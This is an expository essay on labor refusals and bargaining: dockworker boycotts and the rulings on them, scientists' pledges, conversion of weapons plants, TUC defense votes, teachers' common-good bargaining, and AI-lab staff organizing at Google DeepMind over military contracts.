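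The two rulings are compatible because one decided whether the boycott was illegal and the other decided whether an employer could have it stopped at once. Several remedies remained:

- **Damages.** Businesses can sue over a secondary boycott, and an employer can sue over a broken no-strike clause. Either may take years.
- **An injunction for the NLRB.** The agency, but not a private company, can ask a court to halt a suspected secondary boycott. It tried twice in 1980 and failed, partly because one judge thought political disputes fell outside the ban. The Allied ruling has since removed that obstacle.
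- **Arbitration first.** If an arbitrator finds that the stoppage violates the contract, a court can order the union to obey the award. Employers in New Orleans won such an order against the same boycott.
- **Discipline.** An employer can fire those who join a purely political stoppage.

A boycott can still have most of its effect if the legal case against it is slow. The ILA's boycott of Soviet goods lasted about 15 months, until April 1981, when President Reagan lifted the restrictions on selling grain to the Soviets and the union advised its members to resume handling the goods. The Supreme Court first ruled on the boycott nearly a year later. The San Francisco employers had more success. They probably used the route that had worked in New Orleans, since the participant's newsletter mentions arbitration as well as the injunction.

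### Scientists' refusals and pledges

Scientists have usually refused military work individually or by signing a joint statement, without a union to organize them. In January 1947 the Atlantic Monthly published a letter by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A researcher working on guided missiles had asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused and said he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists." But he noted that the government owned the paper and the researcher could request it there. Wiener could withhold future work but not results that others already had, and the paper came out as a book in 1949.

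Ten years later, 18 leading West German physicists and chemists had more leverage, because their country would have struggled to build a nuclear bomb without people like them. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted nuclear arms for the army and had described tactical nuclear weapons as a development of artillery. On April 12, 1957, the scientists, who included Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg and became known as the Göttingen Eighteen, declared that none of them would help make, test or use nuclear weapons.

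Their declaration caused a national debate, and Adenauer met several of the scientists within days. He still won an absolute majority that September, and in 1958 parliament approved weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, though the warheads remained under American control. West Germany never built a bomb, but it had already promised in 1954 not to. The scientists had therefore refused work that their government was not offering, so the case does not show whether their refusal could have stopped a bomb program.

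At MIT, students and professors called for a one-day halt to research on March 4, 1969, to protest the military's influence on science. About 50 senior faculty members had signed the founding statement, and people spent the day at talks and panels. The stoppage was too short to delay any weapon, but its organizers founded the Union of Concerned Scientists, which still campaigns on nuclear weapons. After further protests, MIT also gave up the laboratory that designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The laboratory became independent in 1973 as the Draper Laboratory and continued the same work for the military.

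The largest pledge concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started the pledge in 1985. Signers promised not to seek or accept money from the program. By mid-1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's 20 top-ranked physics departments.

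The program's managers answered that they had more research proposals than they could fund. Most of the budget went to companies and government laboratories, and many signers would never have applied for it, so the pledge did little to hinder the program. It was more useful as public testimony that a majority of the country's best-known physicists thought the plan was a mistake, which made it harder for the administration to claim scientific support. Congress repeatedly gave the program less than Reagan requested, but it also had doubts about the cost and the technology, and how much the pledge influenced those decisions is unknown.

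### What gives a refusal force

A refusal works best at a *bottleneck*, a point that the work has to pass through. East Kilbride was one for Hawker Hunter engines, but most workplaces aren't bottlenecks. If Harrow Labs' chemists refused the mining company's samples, the company could send them to another laboratory the same week.

Workers at a bottleneck also need to be hard to replace. Containers have made dockworkers stronger in one way, since fewer people now move far more goods. Cole argues that the remaining workers still have great power because trade depends on them. But containers also hide the goods. The crews who unloaded the Nedlloyd Kimberley could separate South African wine from the rest of the cargo, while crews at Gioia Tauro need a tip from abroad to know what a container holds.

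If the cargo can go elsewhere, *unity* has to extend to workers at the other ports. Stockton's dockworkers closed off one alternative in 1984. Cole recounts that in 2008, dockworkers in Durban, South Africa, refused to unload three million rounds of ammunition and other arms for Zimbabwe's government, which was violently suppressing its opponents. Workers in several other southern African ports refused too, and the ship returned to China with its cargo. If one port on the route had accepted it, the Durban refusal would have delayed the delivery by little more than a few days.

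Publicity can sometimes make up for weakness in all these respects. In July 1984 Mary Manning, a 21-year-old cashier at a Dunnes Stores shop in Dublin, followed her union's instruction and refused to sell a customer South African grapefruit. The company suspended her, and about a dozen employees went on strike. Although a supermarket can easily replace a dozen cashiers, the strike lasted almost three years. It attracted enough support that it eventually persuaded the Irish government, which could close every route at once, to ban South African imports.

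### Overriding elected governments

During the Port Kembla dispute, Menzies accused the dockworkers of dictating foreign policy and said that only the elected government could decide what the country traded and with whom. This is the main democratic objection to refusals. A few hundred dockworkers are not an elected government, and their decision hurts others, such as BHP's employees or a company that imports wood. Unions can also use this power for any cause. The ILA boycotted the Soviet Union while the ILWU boycotted South Africa, and a union could refuse to load weapons for a country that was defending itself. In 1980 the State Department complained that the ILA's boycott conflicted with American foreign policy, although President Carter was restricting Soviet trade himself.

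Harry Bridges, the ILWU's first president, readily accepted the charge. "Interfere with the foreign policy of the country? Sure as hell!" he said, according to Jacobin's *Dockworkers Worldwide Are About to Strike for Palestine* (2026). A more persuasive reply is that refusing to do a job is different from forbidding it. An elected government may decide to export iron or build a bomb, but its election does not oblige any particular person to help, and it remains free to find others. Menzies had a law for finding other workers, but it failed because almost nobody wanted the work.

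Voters can also learn from refusals what their government is doing. Jacobin reports that in 1978, San Francisco dockworkers discovered that the US military was secretly shipping weapons to Chile. The unions at Gioia Tauro say they want Italy to enforce its own law against sending arms through its ports to countries at war.

The reply is strongest for a scientist like Wiener, whose refusal left everyone else free to act. It is weaker for workers at a bottleneck, because the government may have no one else to do the work, and neutral businesses suffer in the meantime. These workers can partly answer the objection by keeping their refusal narrow and announcing it openly, so that elected officials have to defend the policy or change it. By that standard, the San Francisco dockworkers' refusal of South African goods on one ship is easier to justify than the ILA's 15-month ban on all Soviet trade,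 though the courts found both illegal.

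## When members' jobs depend on weapons

The Rolls-Royce workers in East Kilbride could refuse to service Chile's engines because they had other engines to work on. Employees of a plant that builds only fighter jets have no other work, so they may lose their jobs if their union campaigns successfully against the jets. The same union may also represent teachers or graduate students who want it to oppose a war. AI-lab employees whose shares gain value as their company grows face a related conflict.

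Under US law, a union must represent everyone in a bargaining unit fairly. The Supreme Court held in *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967) that a union breaches this duty only if it acts arbitrarily, discriminates or acts in bad faith, so passing a resolution against a war does not breach it. The stronger constraint is political, because defense workers pay dues, elect officers and can leave the union. Novara Media's *Are Unions Finally Changing Their Relationship With the Arms Trade?* suggests that British unions with members in defense probably fear losing them to rival unions if their support for arms spending weakens.

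### Conversion plans in the US

Some union leaders tried to avoid the conflict through conversion, or switching a weapons plant and its workers to civilian products. Walter Reuther first proposed the reverse. In December 1940, as head of the General Motors department of the United Auto Workers (UAW), he published a plan for car factories to build 500 military planes a day. Car makers resisted, but they switched their plants to military production after the US entered the war.

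In December 1969, during the Vietnam War, Reuther, by then the union's president, gave a Senate committee a plan called "Swords into Plowshares." It would have required each military contractor to put a quarter of its after-tax defense profits into a reserve and prepare a plan for civilian production. The reserve would have helped pay for the changeover and supported workers during it, giving employers a financial reason to plan before the orders stopped. Reuther died in a plane crash five months later, and Congress never adopted the idea.

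Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, wanted every large military plant to have an "alternative use committee," with equal numbers from management and labor, that would choose civilian products while the weapons orders were still coming in. Production workers would need retraining, and so would managers and engineers, because the Pentagon had often covered their costs and they had little practice at making cheap, reliable goods.

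Boeing's experience supports his warning. After the Vietnam War, its helicopter division near Philadelphia began building streetcars for Boston and San Francisco. The streetcars broke down so often that Boston refused the last 40 it had ordered, and Boeing left the business. Norman Augustine, who ran the weapons maker Martin Marietta, later said the industry had no record of success at conversion.

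Senator George McGovern introduced a conversion bill based on Melman's ideas in 1963. The Johnson administration preferred to create new jobs through general tax and spending policy. From 1977 until his death in 1992, Representative Ted Weiss of New York repeatedly introduced a stronger bill that would have required alternative use committees, a year's notice of canceled contracts and income support for displaced workers. It never passed. Contractors did not want to share product decisions with employees, and many members of Congress preferred to defend the weapons contracts in their districts.

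Weiss had an ally in William Winpisinger, who led the International Association of Machinists (IAM) from 1977 to 1989. Many of Winpisinger's members built military aircraft and missiles, yet he co-chaired the disarmament group SANE and campaigned for conversion. His union commissioned a study arguing that high military spending cost machinists more jobs than it created, because the money could have supported civilian manufacturing. Winpisinger stayed in office until he retired, which suggests that defense workers will tolerate a president who opposes the arms race. But he could not offer them civilian work to replace canceled weapons orders.

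### Machinists and auto workers today

The IAM's recent conduct at Boeing was more conventional. On August 4, 2025, about 3,200 members went on strike at the company's plants around St. Louis, according to the union (IAM Union, 2025). They build F-15 and F/A-18 fighters, a training jet and an unmanned aircraft (IndustryWeek, *Boeing Union Votes To End Strike, Accept New Contract*, 2025). The F-15's foreign buyers include Israel and Saudi Arabia, but the strike was about pay.

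*Boeing strike in St. Louis ends after union approves new contract* (Rivas, 2025) reported that the strikers rejected four offers before 68 percent of those voting accepted the fifth. The five-year contract raised general wages by 24 percent and paid a $6,000 signing bonus, $1,000 more than Boeing had offered in August. The union did not get the $10,000 bonus, the employer match for retirement savings or the higher raises for longtime employees that it had demanded. An employee earning the previous average base pay of $75,000 lost about $20,000 over the 101-day strike, not counting strike pay.

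Boeing had hired permanent replacements and warned that it might not be able to guarantee strikers' jobs if they rejected the last offer. Five Democratic senators told the company that untrained replacements would endanger American troops, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley urged it to bargain in good faith because the strikers built crucial weapons. The strikers' political support therefore came partly from the military value of their work. When the strike ended, the IAM Union said in a statement that the strikers were "ready to get back to building the world's most advanced military aircraft."

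In December 2023 the UAW called for a ceasefire in Gaza, the largest US union to do so by then. It also set up a group to study its economic ties to the conflict and how workers could move from military to civilian production. In July 2024 it joined six other unions in asking President Biden to halt military aid to Israel.

The UAW also represents people who build tanks in Lima, Ohio, and drafters who help design submarines for Electric Boat in Connecticut. It did not ask them to stop work. In May 2025 the drafters prepared to strike over pay and then settled. The UAW has avoided an open split by taking positions on war nationally and bargaining over pay at each plant. But nobody has yet lost a job because of its ceasefire policy, so the arrangement has not been seriously tested.

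### Four votes in Britain

Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) has argued over the same conflict in public and reversed its policy twice.

| Year | Motion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Plan for the conversion of weapons plants | Carried |
| 2022 | Drop the 2017 policy and back higher defense spending | Carried, 2,556,000 to 2,469,000 |
| 2025 | Drop the 2022 policy and put public services first | Carried, 2,871,000 to 2,291,000 |
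| 2026 | Build on the 2025 campaign | Carried without a count |

The totals are in the millions because each union's delegation casts votes in proportion to its membership. They do not show how individual members, or defense workers in particular, would have voted.

The 2017 motion came from the Artists' Union England and cited the Lucas Plan. It called for the Labour Party, then in opposition, to set up a "shadow" agency that would draw up conversion plans with plant representatives while "protecting skilled employment and pay levels" (Labour CND, *TUC Congress calls for Shadow Defence Diversification Agency*, 2017). Unite, the largest manufacturing union, supported it. Only Prospect, which represents engineers and other specialists, and GMB, a general union with members in shipyards, spoke against it. Prospect (2017) overstated the text when it described the motion as a call to close down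 defense companies. But the motion guaranteed no orders or money, so defense workers had reason to doubt its promise about jobs. Labour lost the 2019 election and so could not carry out the plan.

GMB got the TUC to reverse the policy in October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Morning Star's *TUC narrowly votes to back higher military spending* reports a majority of 87,000 out of more than five million votes. The successful motion called for a 30-year supply of defense work and support for unions that campaigned for higher military spending. GMB's original version, which the TUC also published, would have made the TUC itself campaign for the increase.

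Nigel Warn, a dockyard worker from Plymouth speaking for GMB, argued that Britain needed to arm itself against dictators and that a gap in submarine orders in the 1990s had done lasting damage. Opponents replied that British weapons were killing civilians in Yemen and that the money should go to public services. TUC's verbatim record, *The 154th Annual Trades Union Congress* (2024), shows that Unite supported the motion "with very serious reservations." Unite's speaker said that building naval support ships in Britain did not require a larger defense budget.

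The Trades Union Congress (TUC) reversed its policy again in September 2025, when it passed a University and College Union (UCU) motion called "Wages not weapons." UCU's general secretary, Jo Grady, said the motion did not call for closing the defense industry, but that unions could not put jobs first when the weapons killed workers elsewhere. Ian Clarke of GMB, who had worked at Rolls-Royce in Derby for 25 years, replied that the motion set workers against each other. Andrew Holland of Unite said a wealth tax could pay for both shipyards and hospitals, according to the TUC's *The 157th Annual Trades Union Congress* (2025).

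Not every union with defense members opposed the motion. PCS, which represents civil servants, including some at the Ministry of Defence, supported it. Its speaker pointed out that the ministry planned to cut about 5,000 jobs by 2030 even as its budget grew.

The 2025 motion offered weapons workers less than the 2017 motion did. Grady asked for money for alternative employment in her speech, but the text of the TUC's *Motion 37 Wages not weapons* included no retraining, wage protection or conversion plan. This gave Unite and GMB a stronger argument that the burden would fall on their members.

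UCU proposed another motion in September 2026, on social security, public services and peace. TUC's *Motion 75 Building real security* builds on the earlier campaign but does not itself oppose higher military spending. Jarvis (2026), in *TUC votes to reiterate opposition to increased defence spending*, reports that the chair judged the motion clearly carried, while Prospect (2026) calls the majority slim. Prospect's leader, Mike Clancy, said raising the matter again risked hanging up a sign that read "Defence workers are not welcome here."

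The votes do not seem to have influenced the government, and a federation that overrules its defense unions can expect ministers to cite those unions against it. *TUC back calls for greater investment in public service wages* (Green, 2026) reports that after the 2026 vote, Defence Secretary Wes Streeting defended the spending increase and told doubters to ask union representatives in GMB, Unite and Prospect about its value.

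### Jobs per billion dollars

Supporters of conversion often argue that civilian spending creates more jobs than military spending. The best-known estimates come from the economists Robert Pollin and Heidi Garrett-Peltier (2011), in *The U.S. Employment Effects of Military and Domestic Spending Priorities*. They used an input-output model, which records what each industry buys from the others. For a jet, the job estimates include the people who build it, the people who make its parts, and the people who work in the shops and restaurants where both groups spend their pay.

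| Use of $1 billion | Jobs supported |
|---|---|
| Military | 11,200 |
| Tax cuts that households spend | 15,100 |
| Clean energy | 16,800 |
| Health care | 17,200 |
| Education | 26,700 |

By these figures, moving $1 billion from the military to education would add 15,500 jobs overall. One reason is that schools spend most of their money on staff, while weapons makers spend more on equipment and materials. Military jobs also tend to pay more, so the same money supports fewer of them. However, Pollin and Garrett-Peltier found that spending on clean energy, health care and education supported more well-paid jobs, as well as more jobs in total, than military spending.

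The ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. The model assumes that new spending creates jobs at the average rate and that people are available to fill them. When unemployment is low, a new school may hire people who already had work.

Campaigners quoted by Middle East Eye say that arms spending in Britain costs £346,000 per job, compared with about £117,000 for purchases by Transport for London (£5.95 billion for 50,750 jobs). These figures are weaker evidence because they may not count jobs in the same way.

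GMB's economic case has a similar weakness. The union said in its 2022 motion that up to 36 pence of every pound spent on defense manufacturing returns to the government in tax. But nurses and teachers pay tax too, so the figure does not show that defense is a better use of the money.

A policy that creates jobs overall can still leave some union members much poorer. If a machinist in St. Louis loses her job, the new teaching jobs may be in another state, and she may not be qualified for them. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers shrank sharply in the 1980s. Even years later, these workers earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have.

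Military contracts do not guarantee local prosperity. Speaking for the transport union RMT in 2025, Alex Gordon noted that Devonport in Plymouth has a naval dockyard and twice the national level of deprivation. This is a reason to invest in other local industries, but it does not show that the area could lose the dockyard without serious harm.

### Keeping members together

A *wage guarantee* deals most directly with members' fears. In 2018 Spain's coal unions accepted the closure of most remaining mines in return for a package worth about €250 million, which included early retirement from age 48, retraining and public investment in mining areas. Older miners gained more certainty than younger people looking for work nearby. A guarantee also depends on the payer staying solvent. From 1984, American car makers paid laid-off UAW members most of their wages through a "jobs bank," but the program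 ended in 2009 when General Motors and Chrysler needed government rescues. A weapons union would do better with a reserve like Reuther's, which the employer fills while orders are strong.

*Retraining* is easier to win but guarantees members less. In 1990 Congress provided $150 million to retrain defense workers as the Cold War ended. The industry lost more than a million jobs over the following years, so the money came to less than $150 per lost job. The Clinton administration spent much more on conversion, but a large share went to technologies with both military and civilian uses. Retraining works best when an employer has agreed to hire the people who complete it.

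*Site-level plans* start from a plant's existing machines and skills. In the 1980s, unions at the Barrow submarine yard in northwest England supported a committee that studied alternatives such as wave power. The yard kept building submarines and shed more than half its workforce in the 1990s. Speakers in the 2022 TUC debate gave more hopeful examples. One said that unions at the Rosyth shipyard in Scotland had persuaded its owner to invest in ship repair, and another cited the Appledore yard in Devon. But Appledore, which reopened under new owners, now has work on naval support ships, so it still depends partly on military orders. The Lucas workers found that a site plan needs a customer as well as a design.

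*Separate votes* would let members at a weapons plant decide on terms that affect only them. The UAW already gives skilled tradespeople such a vote on the parts of a contract that concern only their trades. In 2011 skilled workers at Chrysler rejected a contract that production workers had approved. The union's leaders decided the objections were not specific to the skilled trades and declared the contract ratified. A separate vote therefore gives a minority little protection unless the rules define in advance when it is binding.

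Defense unions have little experience with separate votes on conversion. If one plant could veto the union's policy on war, its members would control a decision that concerns everyone else too. It would be fairer for the full membership to set that policy and for the plant to have a binding vote on the pay, retraining and timetable in any conversion plan the union supports. The union could then oppose a weapon publicly, but it could not agree to a plan for closing the production line until the people who work on it had accepted the terms.

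## Bargaining with the public: teachers and other public employees

Teachers' unions can bargain for the public's benefit more easily than unions with members in weapons plants, because smaller classes and more school nurses help both teachers and students. Since about 2012, several have built on this shared interest through bargaining for the common good, in which a union draws up demands with the people its members serve and brings those demands to contract talks. The name spread after 140 organizers and researchers met at Georgetown University in May 2014, a meeting described in the Kalmanovitz Initiative's *Bargaining for the Common Good*.

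A campaign usually begins before the union has settled its proposals. Organizers ask parents, tenants or patients what they need, as nurses' unions have done in staffing campaigns, and add some of the answers to the proposals. The union may then open the talks to members and the public, so that if managers reject a popular demand, they have to do it in front of the people who want it.

The union also names the financial interests that it believes limit the employer's budget, such as banks, developers or wealthy donors. *Bargaining for the Common Good* (2024), a training presentation by the NEA, the largest US teachers' union, calls this "identifying, exposing and challenging the real opposition." A school district has no profits to share, so a union that wants more than the current budget allows has to persuade voters and legislators to raise more money.

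### Subjects set by state law

The federal test for private employers does not apply to public schools. Each state decides what its public employees may bargain over and whether they may strike. Teachers' strikes are illegal in 37 states, according to *The Effects of Teacher Strikes On Compensation, Working Conditions, and Productivity* (Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg, 2026).

California lists class size among the subjects that school districts must negotiate, and its teachers may strike once mediation and fact-finding have failed. Illinois also allows teachers to strike, but for years Section 4.5 of its school labor law, passed in 1995, let Chicago's schools refuse to negotiate over class size, staff assignments, charter schools (publicly funded but privately run), layoffs and the length of the school day. No other district in the state had this power (Capitol Fax, *Senate prepares to pass long-sought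 CTU bill*, 2021). Chicago teachers could strike over pay and benefits, but only if three-fourths of the union's members voted to do so.

### Los Angeles, 2019

United Teachers Los Angeles (UTLA) made a long list of bargaining demands. Georgetown University's *UTLA & LAUSD bargaining proposals* shows that they covered affordable housing, support for immigrant families and green space on campuses, as well as salaries and class size. In December 2018 the union marched to a museum founded by Eli Broad, a billionaire supporter of charter schools. In January 2019, more than 30,000 teachers went on strike for six school days.

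The strike ended with a 6 percent raise, which the district had already offered. The union made its gains on other issues, and LAUSD and UTLA's *Tentative Agreement 2019-2022* (2019) shows that some of these gains were much stronger than others.

| Subject | What the union won | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| School nurses | A full-time nurse at every school, with 300 new positions over two years | The union could file a grievance if the district fell short |
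| Class size | Four fewer students per class by 2021–22, and six fewer at 90 high-need schools | The contract set yearly steps, but full compliance came only after its end date |
| Random searches of students | Exemptions for 28 schools | The district could end a school's exemption for safety reasons |
| Immigrant families | A lawyer and a telephone hotline | The district had to provide them until July 2021, with help from charity |
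| Green space | A task force and a plan | The contract did not require any particular project |
| Charter schools | A school board vote to ask the state for a moratorium | This was outside the contract, and the state could ignore it |

The nurse clause was the strongest new term because, like a hospital staffing ratio, it is easy to check. If the district missed an October 1 deadline, the union could pursue a grievance after a 30-day pause in which the two sides looked for ways to recruit staff. UTLA's *Article XVIII* (2025) shows that the clause was still in the contract text the two sides were renegotiating in November 2025.

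The agreement deleted a clause that had let the district exceed class-size limits when money was short. But three district officials told LAist that the reductions after 2021–22 depended on a "handshake agreement." The district expected the smaller classes and new staff to cost about $403 million over three years. County regulators warned that the deal was not financially "sustainable on an ongoing basis," Education Week (2019) reported.

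The promises outside the contract depended on the school board, the state and voters. The board passed the charter resolution 5–1. California did not impose the general moratorium the board requested, though a law signed that October gave districts more grounds to reject new charter schools. The district also endorsed a ballot measure to raise taxes on commercial property, according to UTLA (2019), but voters rejected it in 2020. The signed agreement contained nothing on affordable housing.

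### Chicago, 2012 to 2025

In February 2012 the Chicago Teachers Union published a report calling for smaller classes, more art and music, and more nurses and social workers. The union could not legally strike over most of these demands. That September it went on strike for seven school days, citing pay and benefits as its legal grounds, while its members talked publicly about conditions in their schools. Mayor Rahm Emanuel asked a court to end the strike, arguing that the union's real aims included issues it could not legally strike over. The judge did not rule immediately, and the union's delegates ended the strike the next day.

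The union won limits on using test scores to judge teachers, and the district agreed to hire more art, music and gym teachers. But the contract gave the union no control over school closings, and the district closed about 50 schools in 2013.

The union also campaigned against the city setting aside some property taxes for development projects. In 2016 Emanuel released surplus from these funds, including about $88 million for the schools, which helped avert another strike. Here the union clearly won money for a contract by naming a financial interest.

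The 2019 strike lasted 11 school days and followed the same legal strategy as the 2012 strike. The union had rejected Mayor Lori Lightfoot's offer of a 16 percent raise over five years and pressed for smaller classes and more staff. The final contract kept the 16 percent raise and also promised a nurse and a social worker in every school by 2023–24, plus $35 million a year to reduce overcrowding. The district could agree to this because Section 4.5 in effect made class size a permissive subject of bargaining. Lightfoot refused to put the union's affordable housing program into the contract.

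In late 2020, during the pandemic, the district cited the restriction in Section 4.5 when it refused to bargain over reopening schools, while the union argued that reopening was a matter of health and safety, Law360 reported. Lightfoot had campaigned on repealing the section but now warned that repeal would interfere with reopening. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the repeal in April 2021.

For the next contract, the union had a 65-member bargaining team and held four two-hour sessions that the public could watch, according to Rethinking Schools' *The Chicago Teachers Union Is Showing Us How to Fight Trump*. The Illinois Policy Institute (2024), a think tank critical of the union, counted more than 700 proposals and estimated their cost at $10.2 billion or more. The contract members approved in April 2025 will cost about $1.4 billion over four years, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school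 board approves contract with Chicago Teachers Union* (2025). Southwest Regional Publishing (2025) reported that it was the union's first contract in 15 years without a strike vote.

Chicago teachers cannot go straight to an arbitrator over an extra student, although news reports described the new class-size limits as enforceable. Under the Chicago Teachers Union's *28-4. Oversized Classrooms Entitled to Automatic Investigation Support*, the district "shall aspire" to keep kindergarten classes to 25 children, and a 26th child triggers extra support. The 2019 contract had set the limit at 28 and required an automatic investigation only at 32.

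A council with six members each from the union and the district, plus a neutral tiebreaker, decides what further help a class gets. An arbitrator can rule on whether the district followed the process and carried out the council's decisions, according to the Chicago Teachers Union's *28-2. Enforcement of BOARD Policy on Class Size*. The union therefore has influence over crowded classrooms, but no guarantee that a class will stay under the limit.

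The immigration clause is firmer. According to the Chicago Teachers Union's *46-7. Sanctuary Schools and Sanctuary Employer*, it bars schools from admitting federal immigration agents unless they have a criminal warrant signed by a federal judge. A principal can apply the rule at the school door, and a parent can tell whether the school has broken it. The union first won this protection in 2019.

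The broadest demands mostly led to committees. The Chicago Teachers Union's *45-4. Standing Committees* describes joint bodies on housing, climate, school meals and the budget. The housing committee advises the district on helping homeless students, and the budget committee can see financial information and make recommendations. The climate section also requires the district to update its climate plan by mid-2026. Three other committees can jointly direct $2.5 million a year toward reducing workloads. According to the Illinois Policy Institute's *Chicago Teachers Union contract will be costly*, the union did not get everything it sought on the district's investments, including a ban on those it thought contributed to climate change.

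### Shared deadlines in Minnesota

Unions in Minneapolis and St. Paul tried to combine the leverage of workers at different employers. Over several years, they timed contract deadlines for janitors, nursing home staff, teachers and city employees to coincide, and planned joint demands with tenant, faith and immigrant groups. They set March 2, 2024, as the common deadline.

Thousands of janitors and some nursing home workers went on strike the following week. St. Paul teachers, who had set a strike date of March 11, settled without walking out. Minnesota had strengthened the teachers' position in 2023 by making staffing ratios a bargaining subject.

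Each union had its own contract dispute, so the unions could strike at the same time over their own terms without staging an unlawful strike in support of one another. Aligning the contracts takes years, since a union may have to accept a shorter or longer contract so that it expires on the shared date. It is hard to tell how much the alignment added to each settlement, because the unions had leverage of their own.

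### What teachers' strikes achieve

Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg collected data on 745 US teachers' strikes between 2007 and 2024. They compared districts before and after their first strike with similar districts that never had one. Five years after a strike, teachers' pay and benefits were 6 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, a gain of $7,629 a year. Districts also had about half a student fewer per teacher. They paid for both changes with new revenue and did not cut other staff. An earlier version of the study, *The Causes and Consequences of U.S. Teacher Strikes*, estimated the pay gain at 8 percent.

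Test scores did not change much on average. But strikes of ten days or more, about a tenth of the total, were followed by a small drop in math scores that lasted through the next school year. Chicago's 2019 strike lasted at least ten days.

These results provide only limited evidence about common-good bargaining. Only 11 percent of the strikes included demands on subjects such as housing or immigration, while 89 percent involved pay or benefits. The spending data end in 2019–20, so the five-year estimates cannot include the Los Angeles strike or Chicago's 2019 strike. Lyon and colleagues also found that pay rose after strikes only in states where striking was illegal. California and Illinois allow strikes, and in both Los Angeles and Chicago the final raise matched an offer made before the strike, although the threat of a strike may have improved that offer.

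A union that depends on public money also needs to know whether a strike turns parents against it. In *Schooled by Strikes?*, Hertel-Fernandez, Naidu and Reich surveyed 4,468 adults in early 2019 in six states where teachers had walked out in 2018. Sixty-six percent supported the walkouts and 15 percent opposed them.

People who already liked unions may have paid more attention to the walkouts, so the researchers also compared parents whose children were just inside the usual school ages with parents whose children were just too young or too old for school. The first group was more likely to have experienced a walkout directly. Its support for teachers and their unions was higher by a fifth of a standard deviation, or about 30 percent of the gap between union members and nonmembers. These parents were also more willing to strike at their own jobs, but not clearly more interested in joining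 a union.

The comparison group had only 136 parents, so the estimates are imprecise. Parents with children in school may also favor teachers for other reasons. The effect was weaker among single parents, who may have had the most trouble finding child care. *When Do Mass Labor Strikes Reshape the Public?*, a later study by Hertel-Fernandez of a 2019 grocery strike, again found that exposure increased support for the strikers. The evidence therefore suggests that a union can strike without losing public support. But most of the teachers' walkouts in the survey were short and concerned pay and school funding, so the evidence does not show how parents would react to a long strike over housing or climate policy.

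### Who should decide public policy

The main criticism is that union negotiators, whom the public did not elect, use contract talks to set policy and spend public money. Harry Wellington and Ralph Winter made a version of this argument in a 1969 law review article. They thought a public employees' strike could give one interest group too much power, because residents who need the service will press officials to settle quickly, and other groups have no comparable way to put pressure on them.

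Critics have a newer concern in Chicago, where Brandon Johnson, the mayor during the 2025 negotiations, had worked for the union, which also helped pay for his campaign. Taxpayers could reasonably ask who was bargaining hard for them. Community partners do not fully solve this problem, because the union chooses them and may leave out parents who disagree, such as those who want more charter schools.

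Supporters reply that a union can only propose terms, and public officials must approve them. Los Angeles's elected school board voted on the 2019 agreement. Chicago's partly elected board voted on the 2025 contract, and the spending still depends on yearly budget decisions, according to the Chicago Board of Education's *Approve and Ratify Tentative Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2025). Ordinary contracts also involve public money and are usually negotiated in private, so open sessions can give residents more information.

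This reply works well for nurses and class sizes, which are part of teachers' working conditions. It is weaker for subjects far from the classroom, because a board must accept or reject the whole contract and may approve a policy it dislikes to end a strike. A long contract can also limit what later officials can do. Chicago's contract runs until June 2028, well into the term of the fully elected board that takes office in January 2027. The Los Angeles approach to charter schools is easier to defend, because the union used its leverage to get a public vote on a separate resolution and the state kept the final decision.

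## The union drive at Google DeepMind and organizing at US AI labs

Los Angeles teachers could file a grievance under their contract with the district if a school lacked a nurse. Employees of the leading AI companies have had no such contract, so they have relied on petitions, open letters and resignations. In 2026, staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, began seeking collective bargaining instead.

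### Protest without a union

Project Maven was a US Department of Defense program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. In response, Google gave up the contract and publicly promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. But the military continued Maven with other contractors and has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

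Google removed its promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. At the same time, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Employees could not enforce the promise because it was only a company policy.

The next dispute began at Anthropic, a rival company, which refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose," a term that critics feared would allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labeled the company a "supply chain risk," which Anthropic challenged in court. Turner, a researcher who had tried to stop Google from making a similar deal, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Jeff Dean, Google's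 chief scientist, signed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Google agreed to the "any lawful purpose" term in late April 2026, as did OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter opposing the deal, but Google went ahead with it. Jenn Crider, a Google spokeswoman, said the company was proud to support national security and agreed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight." The employees worried that Google could do little to enforce such limits once its models were running on classified military networks.

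In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of several other labs backed him. It is unclear how much the letter influenced these executives. By early December, Congress had not passed a law to bring about a slowdown.

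Current and former Google employees told Nolan that they had lost leverage since Maven, partly because of layoffs across the industry. Google had also fired dozens of people after the 2024 sit-ins over its Israeli cloud contract. One DeepMind researcher described unionizing as a way of "restoring that leverage."

### From a members' vote to a request for a ballot

The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for tech workers, asked its members at DeepMind whether they wanted it to seek recognition, and 98% of those who voted said yes. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) dates the vote to April, but the CWU's own press release, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), dates it to May. Only existing CWU members could vote, so the result is weak evidence of what other employees think.

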